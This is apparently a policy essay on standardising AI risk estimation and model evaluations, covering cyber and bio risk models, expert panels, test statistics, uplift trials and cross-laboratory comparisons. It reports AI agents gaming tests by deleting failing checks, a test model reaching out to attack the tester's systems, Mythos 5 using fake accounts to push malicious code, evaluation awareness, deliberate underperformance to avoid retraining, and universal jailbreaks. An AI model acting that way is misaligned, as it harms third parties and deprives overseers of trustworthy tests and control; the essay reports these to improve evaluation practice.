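People who misuse AI also adapt. If one model blocks them, they can switch to another or try a different kind of attack, whereas saccharin has the same effect on the body whatever limit regulators publish. This alone can make a good estimate out of date within months. The worst harms, such as an epidemic started by one person, have hardly any past cases from which to calculate a rate. AI assessors therefore fill many of the gaps by asking experts.

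### Two estimates for cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far comes from the French non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers first estimated these without AI, using crime statistics and case studies. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a firm's files and demand money, they got:

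10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% comes from multiplying uncertain estimates for nine steps, some with very wide ranges. The chance of getting in is 25% to 90%, with a best guess of 60%, and the chance of running malicious code once inside is 20% to 90%. Multiplying all nine low figures gives an overall chance of about 0.1%, and multiplying the high ones gives about 43%. This exaggerates the uncertainty, because nine estimates will rarely all be wrong in the same direction. Murray and colleagues instead used *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times to show how the results vary.

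To find out how AI changes the inputs, the team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The team used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer separately, see each other's reasoning and then answer again. For each input, an expert gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. They did this for AI models at five levels of ability, defined by the hardest hacking task a model could complete. The ransomware risk model alone required 50 sets of answers from each expert. After the first round, the experts discussed their disagreements in an online workshop.

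According to the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert's range shows how unsure that expert is about the true average. It doesn't include the ordinary variation between good and bad years, so a government planning for a bad year would need a wider range.

The experts weren't always careful. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. The experts' combined results included a few very large losses, which pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated values. The average was therefore much higher than the median, so a standard has to specify which one assessors should report.

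For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, play five different experts in place of a human panel. In the ransomware case, where a comparison was possible, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates could be more than ten times the simulated one. With AI, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine cases and fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which seems right.

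People writing a standard may be tempted to save money by allowing AI models to serve as simulated experts. Agreement among the models should be treated as weak evidence, because models trained on similar text will tend to repeat similar numbers whether or not those are correct. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that AI models gave an average of 10.2%, with little variation, when asked the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The middle 90% of answers from 1,321 human researchers ranged from 0% to 70%.

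Anterola and colleagues made a broader estimate. They considered how much more harm cybercrime would do if a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, were available to the public. They started with worldwide cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, divided them among ten kinds of attack, and arrived at a central estimate of $67.9 billion a year in extra harm. The starting figure is uncertain, and using $100 billion or $1 trillion changes the result to $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion. They chose most of the other inputs themselves and call them illustrative.

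About $50 billion of the $67.9 billion comes from common crimes such as phishing, and would remain even if the model failed every attempt at the advanced test attack used to measure its ability. The calculation also counts only additional attacks. It leaves out any improvement in existing criminals' attacks, which is the effect the invented example above measures. If 30% of existing phishing attempts succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, the total would rise by $4.8 billion. The estimate also leaves out defenders' use of AI. If defenders cancelled three quarters of the harm from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

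The paper also shows how easily probabilities get mixed up. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, which suggests a success rate of 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps gives 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. But the step probabilities come from SaferAI's ransomware baseline, which describes criminals attacking real businesses without AI, while the 60% is for an AI model attacking a test network. The gap may be partly due to the effect of AI and partly to test networks being easier to attack. A standard should require assessors to specify, for every probability, who is attacking, what they are attacking and which tools they have.

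### How good are the experts?

Past cases are rarest for biological attacks, so estimates depend even more on judgement. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models the risk of a single person or very small group starting an epidemic. The model has six inputs: the number of people of each type, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try, how likely an attack is to spread, and how many people would die. Righetti then supposed that AI enabled another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped with planning.

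| | Without this help | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

Each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. Most of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever try, is the same in both columns, so the increase is less uncertain than either total. The ranges can therefore overlap a good deal, as they do here, without implying that AI might make no difference. Eleven reviewers who made their own estimates got a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

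Estimates like these are hard to check, but a trial in 2025 allowed researchers to test one input. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports how 77 people had predicted the results. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the group without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

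The virologists did worst, with a median prediction of 40%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, did best, but still predicted 16%. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence for choosing forecasters over virologists. But the results do show how far off a panel can be. The median predictions were that AI would more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%, and the trial found no clear benefit. When Parry and colleagues told the participants the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, and their answers moved closer together.

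Experts can also underestimate how well AI will do on tests. In another survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert thought that the yearly risk of an epidemic killing 100,000 people would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts didn't expect AI to reach these abilities before 2030, but it had already reached some of them, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*. Experts did overestimate how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory, but that error may not last, since the trial used models that are now more than a year old.

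Larger panels don't solve this if everyone shares the same mistake. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recruited 272 experts in 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds, and asked them to spread their probability across levels of harm. This is better than asking for a single number because it separates frequent small harms from rare disasters, but readers still can't tell whose answers to trust. A standard could have assessors include some questions whose answers will soon be known, such as the result of a trial in progress, and publish how each expert did.

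### The objection of false precision

A critic could reasonably say that this arithmetic makes guesses look like measurements. "$67.9 billion" has three significant figures, but it is based on an estimate that could be too high by a factor of five or too low by a factor of two. Readers will remember the number without its caveats. A developer could also adjust a dozen uncertain inputs until the result was acceptable, and a regulator would struggle to prove any one of them wrong.

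Giving the estimate as a range only partly solves the problem. If the limit were $10 million a year, the invented example's range of $0.1 million to $96 million would not settle whether the model passed. It would show where to spend money on research, since a better estimate of the cost of an attack would narrow the range more than a better estimate of how many attackers use the model. But someone would still have to decide whether the model passed before that research was finished.

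Assessors can also use ordered levels, such as low, medium and high. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that existing risk management standards allow words, ordered levels or numbers, depending on the purpose. Levels are easier to agree on, but "low" may mean one chance in a hundred to one assessor and one in a million to another. Defining the levels with numbers fixes this. For example, the levels could be losses under $1 million, $1 million to $10 million, $10 million to $100 million, and so on. The invented example would be in the second level, with a range covering the first three. Assessors should report that range too, because the level alone hides the uncertainty, as a single number does.

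The best argument for using numbers is that assessors have to state their assumptions. The sevenfold gap above came to light only because Anterola and colleagues published their probabilities step by step, and a reader could trace them to their source. Two assessors who both write "high risk" may have very different assumptions without ever finding out. Righetti recommends combining numbers with a written account of the threat, which can include intelligence about real groups that no formula would capture.

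Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) argue in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that when governments can't estimate how likely or severe a harm is, they should make society more resilient. In the invented example, better backups might cut the cost of each successful attack from $5 million to $1 million, whichever AI model the attackers used. This is good advice for a government, but a developer deciding whether to release a model next week can't wait for every company to improve its backups.

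A sensible standard would therefore require a written pathway, baseline and list of assumptions for every serious risk, but require numbers only where evidence supports them. There are enough past cases of cybercrime to estimate a rough range. Anterola and colleagues applied the same method to biological attacks but declined to give a figure because the evidence was too thin. There is even less evidence for loss of control, because there is no yearly number of attempts to start from. Under Codex rules, when there is evidence of a risk but the data are insufficient, the Codex Alimentarius Commission should not write a standard but should consider a less demanding text, such as a code of practice, that the available evidence can support.

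## Measuring what a model can do and how it behaves

Some inputs to a risk estimate come from structured tests of the AI model, called *evaluations*. These measure, for example, how often the model can break into a network or how much it helps a beginner. If a developer reports only that its model scored 40% on a virology quiz, an official can't tell whether the model could look things up, whether better instructions would have raised the score to 70%, or whether knowing the answers would help anyone grow a virus. A standard has to make the developer answer such questions before the score counts as evidence about a risk.

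In July 2026 the International Network of government AI institutes, now abbreviated NAAIMES, completed its first guidance for testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asks testers to decide in advance why they are testing and what they want to measure, and to justify their choice of tasks. They then design a *protocol*, which covers the questions, their wording, the model's settings and the grading. The guidance also notes that the EU Code of Practice requires evaluations to have *internal validity* (the score reflects the ability in question and not a software bug or leaked answers), *external validity* (the result carries over to real conditions) and *reproducibility* (other testers can get the same result).

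The guidance covers only computer-graded tests, which are mostly sets of questions. It leaves out most of the tests that best reflect real harm: tests of agents carrying out tasks, trials with people, tests of how a model tends to behave, and attempts to get past its safeguards.

### Question sets

Question sets are the easiest kind of test to run. A computer can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon and grade the answers, often with the help of a second model. This shows what the model knows and whether it can reason through a short problem, but not whether it can finish a long job or whether anyone could use its answers.

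Question sets also become less useful over time. Once the questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well from memory. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A test also stops distinguishing between the leading models once they all score close to 100%.

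Asking each question several times can get more information from an easy test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, asking each question six times. The questions are easy for people (one asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam) and come in 136 groups of four similar ones. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra did this for 92.4% of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind on single tries, at 91.2%, but 29.4 points behind on this stricter measure, at 63.0%.

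If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its stricter score would have been about 70% (0.978 to the 16th power). It scored much higher because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Users can learn to avoid errors only if they consistently happen in the same place.

The right way to count a model's successes depends on the risk. If a model succeeds at a hacking task 40% of the time and each try is independent, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries and a 1% chance of succeeding all five times. The 92% matters for an attacker who can try again, and the 1% for a hospital that relies on the model for defence. A developer could truthfully report any of the three figures, so a standard has to specify which one to use for each risk.

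Kelly and colleagues also asked four people to answer one question from each group, with only pen and paper. Their score was 90.8%, up from 80.3% before the researchers removed questions that people found hard or that had faults. A human baseline therefore means little unless testers also report who the people were, what they could use and how the questions were picked. Faults are common even in careful work. After the researchers had narrowed the set to 251 groups that people found easy, they checked again and dropped 115 for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

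### How many tries are enough

Luck affects every score. A model that succeeds in 40 of 100 tries has an estimated success rate of 40%, and the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The true rate, which the testers would find after a huge number of tries, could therefore easily be 30% or 50%. The formula fails when there are no successes, because it gives a margin of zero. Testers can instead ask how high the true rate could be before a run of 100 failures became very unlikely. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of 100 failures is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, which is about 5%. So the true rate could still be about 3% even if all 100 tries fail.

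| Result | True rates that fit it, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 of 1,000 | 37% to 43% |
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 100 | Up to 3% |
| 0 of 1,000 | Up to 0.3% |

The bottom half of the table shows why rare harms are hard to detect in testing. If a model did something dangerous in 0.1% of conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it more than a third of the time, yet a million conversations with the public would produce about 1,000 cases. The tests that matter most are also the most expensive to repeat. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at a simulated network attack, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 31% to 83%. That result fed into one of the estimates of cybercrime losses.

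Detecting a small difference between two models takes many test questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's AI safety institute, gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 out of 100. The uncertainty range for the first score is 74% to 89%, so the second model may not be better. Distinguishing a four-point gap from chance would take roughly 600 questions, or fewer if the testers compared the two models question by question.

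Testers learn less about a model by repeating a question than by adding a new one. If they ask ten questions ten times each, and the model always gets the same four right, they have 100 answers but have learned about only ten questions. The margin of error is then about 30 percentage points, rather than the 10 they would get by treating the answers as coming from 100 different questions. NIST has tested a statistical method on 22 models and three question sets, and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A standard should stop testers from counting repeats as new questions, though it doesn't need to require that method.

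### Elicitation

All of these margins assume that the testers got the model's best performance. The effort they put into this, through better instructions, tools, more time to reason or extra training, is called *elicitation*. If elicitation is poor, repeating the test won't correct the result.

How much a model reasons before answering can greatly change its score. On the stricter measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% when it answered without reasoning first and 44.7% on the same questions when it reasoned at length. If a standard had set a limit of 40%, this setting alone would have determined whether the model exceeded it.

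Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When a model fails at a dangerous task, testers know only that they didn't get it to succeed with the effort they made. People who want to misuse the model may have months to work on it, and they can share what they learn. A developer that wants to release its model has little reason to try as hard, so a standard can't let each developer decide how much effort to make.

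Too much adjustment can cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. Suppose testers try 20 sets of instructions on the same 50 questions and report the best score. If all 20 are equally good and the model's true rate is 40%, luck alone will push the best score to about 53%. NAAIMES calls this kind of mistake one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends adjusting the instructions on part of the questions, typically 70% to 80%, and keeping the rest for the final score. With a very large set of questions, testers can keep a bigger share for the final score.

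Safeguards complicate the scoring, because a refusal looks like a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions were harmless, and this alone lowered its stricter score by 4.4 points. On questions about pathogens, refusals could hide most of a model's knowledge. Testers should switch the safeguards off to measure what a model is able to do, and leave them on to measure what the public can get out of it. For a severe risk, a standard should require both tests.

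Elicitation has no natural end point. A workable rule would set a minimum budget and require testers to report the score at several levels of spending. If the score is still rising at the highest level, the developer should describe it as a lower bound.

### Agents at work

In an agent task, the model gets tools and a goal and works through many steps by itself. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, it must find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. Such an exercise is much closer to a real attack than a quiz on computer security is, because the model has to detect its own mistakes and recover from them. But a test network may have no defenders, and building a realistic one takes skilled people a long time.

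Agents also find ways to pass a test without doing the task. They may look up the answer online or delete the check they were failing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. Someone has to read the records of what an agent did to know whether its score reflects the ability being tested.

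Making a test more realistic can make it dangerous. In 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a capture-the-flag task with the model's cyber safeguards off, and gave it internet access to match what a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

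AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It has since tightened its control of internet access and started monitoring tests as they run, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). These changes were clearly necessary, but an agent without free use of the internet may do worse in tests than it would in a criminal's hands, and a lower score next year could reflect the new restrictions. Test reports therefore need to state exactly what access the agent had. The International Network plans to focus its next guidance on agents, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

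### Trials with people

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous is to give it to some people and not to others, then compare their results. Researchers call the difference *uplift*. The largest published laboratory trial of this kind is the 153-novice trial whose results experts had tried to predict. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly split the novices into two groups and gave one group the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks, and the staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used AI.

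Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) succeeded at the three main tasks, which is too few to show that AI didn't help. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI raising it 2.6-fold. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the group without AI to succeed, but the tasks were much harder than expected. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have missed it about two times in three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, a trial roughly four times the size of the largest so far.

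Other results from the same trial suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also analyzed all five tasks together, which they decided to do after the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on almost every step the researchers tracked. A standard could require step-by-step records like these, since they provide information even when hardly anyone finishes.

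The trial also suggests that question sets can overstate how much a model helps people in practice. Leading models were already beating experts on written tests of biology, yet beginners got only a modest benefit from them in a laboratory. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource. The benefit may have been modest partly because participants didn't get the most out of the AI, and 40% never showed it a picture of their work. However, those who used it more didn't do better at growing cells.

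Today's risk could be higher than these results suggest, because newer models may help more and the participants had only four hours of training in using AI. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. The results can also depend on who takes part. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points to work by the research organisation RAND showing that very small differences in expertise and resources can have large effects on the results. One laboratory might recruit history students and another biology graduates, and both might call their participants "novices". A standard should therefore define the kind of person a trial is meant to represent.

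### Behaviour under temptation

The tests described so far measure what a model can do, or help someone do. Testing whether it will misbehave when it has the chance is a significantly harder scientific problem, according to AISI. In a typical test, the model works as an assistant in a simulated company and has an opportunity to break a rule. For example, it might be about to miss a deadline and find a password it has no permission to use. Testers can vary the pressure and count how often the model breaks the rule.

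The main difficulty is that models increasingly notice when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the UK institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* gives much lower figures for earlier models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 voicing such suspicions in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits and its predecessors in 1% to 3%. These figures come from different tests, so they don't measure how fast awareness has grown.

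A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently from usual, as drivers do when they see a speed camera, so the test may provide little evidence of its usual behaviour. In an invented example, a model behaves well in all 100 runs, which would suggest that it misbehaves at most 3% of the time. But it suspected a test in 96 of those runs. Only the other four show how it behaves without that suspicion, and four good results out of four are compatible with misbehaviour in up to 53% of cases.

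The 96% doesn't prove that the model acted differently because of its suspicions. If it suspected a test just as often while doing real work, the test would still be a fair sample of its behaviour. Testers therefore need to compare this rate with how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. There is some evidence that awareness changes behaviour. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers strengthened it.

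This makes improvements hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models better behaved than Mythos 5, but that the two disagree on whether the reason is better training or awareness of being tested. Awareness could also affect tests of ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model might deliberately do badly on a dangerous task if it recognised that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal from use.

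Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-ran the UK incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating this behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. This seems right, because a model that can wrongly conclude this in a test can also do so in real use.

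Testers can make the simulation more convincing by using realistic files and tool replies. They shouldn't simply train the model to stop mentioning tests, since it might still recognise them without saying so. NAAIMES tells testers to report any awareness of being tested that a model expresses, but warns that a model that expresses none may still be aware. For now, a standard shouldn't let developers rely on good behaviour in tests alone. It should also require them to monitor the model in real use, starting with its use by their own staff.

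### Attacks on the safeguards

A developer may still release a model that has a dangerous ability if it adds safeguards, and someone then has to test them. Testers act as attackers and try to get forbidden help from the model. The most valuable discovery is a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round the model's safety rules. The time AISI's testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025. But they could still bypass every system they tested in some way.

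The time it takes to break a safeguard is a useful measure because it shows how much work an attacker would have to do. But it depends on the attacker's skill, so two teams can get very different results for the same safeguard. It also applies only to the first person who finds the method. If that person publishes it, everyone else can break the safeguard in a few minutes, until the developer fixes the problem.

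Counting blocked requests can be even more misleading. A safeguard that blocks all 100 requests in a test might still let through 3% of similar requests. If each new wording had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 100 more wordings would have a 95% chance of getting at least one answer. Testers should therefore be free to adapt their requests to what the model has already refused, as an attacker would. AISI has published recommended practices and a template for these tests, which a standard could use as a starting point.

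### What a test report should state

Readers need some basic facts to interpret the result of any test a developer uses. The entries below are for an invented hacking test.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether the model can break into a small company's network without human help |
| Model version | The exact version and date, and which company's servers ran it |
| Safeguards | Off, with a second set of results with them on |
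| Tools | Command line and common hacking software, no internet |
| Budget | Up to 8 hours and $200 of computing per attempt, with the score still rising at that limit |
| Elicitation | 12 sets of instructions, tried on 20 practice tasks that the final test didn't include |
| Number of tries | 25 tasks, 4 attempts at each |
| Result | 40% of attempts succeeded, with a range of 25% to 55% after allowing for repeats |
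| Grading | By computer, with a person checking 30 attempts |
| Human baseline | Five professionals with the same tools and time limit, who succeeded in 60% of attempts |
| Signs of test awareness | In 30 of 100 attempts |
| Known flaws | One task had an unintended shortcut, and the testers counted the three attempts that used it as failures |

Most of these items appear in the guidance from NAAIMES or ISED. The company serving the model matters because companies can run the same model in ways that change its abilities, for example by compressing it to save money. ISED would add the tester's conflicts of interest, which many reports leave out. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted crucial context of this kind.

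Some test details shouldn't be public. Questions about making a weapon could help someone build it, and a description of a successful jailbreak is a set of instructions for repeating it. ISED suggests publishing how testers built and checked the question set, but giving the sensitive parts only to trusted bodies such as government institutes.

### Whether the science is ready

Many people who do this work doubt that it is mature enough to standardise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the measurement science of AI safety "relatively immature" in its 2024 *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* still described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge", even for question sets, the simplest kind of test. In October the UK's AISI chose to start with best practice that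 "could later inform formal technical standards", as it explained in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026).

Another objection is political. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that policymakers already invoke evaluations as if they were standards reached through deliberation and consensus, even though the companies selling AI play a large part in designing them. On this view, an official standard could give undeserved authority to a test that a company favours.

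The best reply is that rules for reporting can come before rules for testing. A standard can require developers to record how they elicited a model's abilities before anyone knows the right way to do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites one such reporting standard, STREAM, for chemical and biological tests, and *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes another that covers model versions and elicitation. Reporting rules should also last longer than any particular test. The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* date from May to July 2026, when at least one leading model failed each of them. By November, the best model was answering almost all of them correctly, but a rule requiring developers to state the number of tries and how they counted them was as useful as before.

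Members of the International Network agree that testers should describe their methods and estimate their uncertainty. They haven't agreed on how flexible a reporting template should be, according to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. A rigid template would make results easier to compare but might not suit a laboratory trial and a quiz equally well. A short compulsory core, with extra pages for each kind of test, would probably be enough to start with.

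A developer can follow reporting rules perfectly and still run a poor test. A standard can make this less tempting by attaching a consequence to each gap in the reported testing. For example, if a report doesn't show that the developer seriously tried to elicit a dangerous ability, the developer shouldn't be able to use a low score as evidence that the model lacks it.

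## Making results agree between laboratories and countries

Suppose two laboratories in different countries test the same AI model under the same standard. One finds that the model succeeds at a hacking test 42% of the time, and the other finds 55%. If models need stronger safeguards at 50% or above, this one needs them in one country but not in the other, and developers will soon learn to hire the laboratory that reports lower scores. A standard that allows such different results lacks reproducibility, even if both reports are complete.

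Drafters can find out whether a method is reproducible only by having laboratories try it on the same object and compare their results. The institutes that maintain the standards for the kilogram and the volt have done this for decades.

### How measurement institutes check each other

In October 1999, the heads of national measurement institutes began signing an arrangement drawn up by the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), *Mutual recognition of national measurement standards and of calibration and measurement certificates* (1999). Under it, each institute accepts the others' certificates, so a weight that the Korean institute has calibrated doesn't need a second calibration in Germany.

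The institutes earn this trust through "key comparisons". For example, a one-kilogram steel weight might travel from institute to institute, and each would weigh it and report the result with its uncertainty. The organisers calculate a reference value, usually from the participants' results. A public database then shows how far each institute's result was from that value, and the uncertainty of that difference. Each institute must also have a quality-control system, which experts from other institutes may come and inspect.

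The arrangement commits the institutes that sign it, but it isn't a treaty and creates no legal obligations. It doesn't necessarily commit the regulators in their countries, who can decide later whether to rely on it. AI institutes could copy this without waiting for their governments to agree on any rules. The arrangement started with 38 countries and two international organisations and covered 258 institutes by January 2021, according to *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021) from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), which coordinates the work. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) counted almost 1,400 comparisons in the database.

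Ordinary laboratories use a simpler version called *proficiency testing*. For example, an organiser sends samples of the same blood to a hundred medical laboratories and scores each one on how close its cholesterol reading is to the accepted value. Laboratories take part routinely because a method that worked last year can go wrong when a machine or a member of staff changes.

### Scoring a disagreement

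The usual score divides the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

score = difference ÷ √(first margin² + second margin²)

The margins are 95% margins of error. If the two laboratories in the hacking example reported 42% ± 6 and 55% ± 7, the difference would be 13 percentage points and the combined uncertainty √(36 + 49) ≈ 9.2, giving a score of 13 / 9.2 ≈ 1.4. A score above 1 means the laboratories disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. It doesn't show which laboratory is wrong, or whether both are.

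A laboratory can improve its score by reporting a larger uncertainty. If both laboratories had reported ± 10, the combined uncertainty would be 14.1 and the score 0.9, so their results would officially agree despite being on opposite sides of the 50% limit. A standard therefore needs to set a maximum for the reported uncertainty as well as for the score.

The formula also assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent. If both ask a model the same 200 questions, an unusually easy or hard set affects both results, so they should differ by less than the formula allows. Comparing the results question by question is a stricter check. A bigger problem is that AI testers' margins of error usually cover only chance and leave out the effect of the testers' own choices, such as how much the model may write before it answers. The first international comparison showed how much those choices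 affect results.

### The International Network

The International Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), dated 20 November, asks for six qualities in a risk assessment:

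- *actionable*: it can guide a decision, for example by comparing the risk with a limit
- *transparent*: it discloses methods and results as far as safety, privacy and commercial interests allow
- *comprehensive*: it uses several methods and covers a broad range of real harms
- *multistakeholder*: it draws on people from government, companies, universities and civil society
- *iterative*: assessors repeat it regularly, before and after release
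- *reproducible*: outside evaluators can repeat and check it

The last item applies only "to the extent possible", and members remain free to adapt any assessment to their own rules. The statement doesn't specify how close two results have to be.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops "safety" but describes the work on reproducibility well. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the renaming as a change of mandate too. The UK became coordinator for 2026.

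### Three rounds of joint testing

| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results first published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Mainly Singapore and the UK, with some repeats by Australia and Japan | Singapore (fraud and leaks), the UK, EU and Australia (hacking), with variations by France and South Korea |
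| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed agents for fraud and leaks, two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
| Main sources of disagreement or error | Answer extraction, length limits, instructions | Graders, translation | Graders, translation, faulty tasks |

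The first exercise was a trial run with deliberately easy tests. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples, and had it reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, more than five points below the highest. The institutes shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much they let the model write. A model that reaches the limit before giving its final answer gets no credit, even if it was about to give the right one. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

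That left the UK at 94.8% ± 0.6 and the US at 96.4% ± 0.5. These margins match one standard error for a test of 1,319 questions, so 95% margins would be roughly twice as wide. The score is then 1.6 ÷ √(1.2² + 1.0²), or about 1.0, which is borderline agreement, even though the test covers school maths and the three expert teams met every week. The difference is probably real, because the institutes asked the same questions. It may come from the worked examples, since the UK didn't use the same eight as the US and Singapore.

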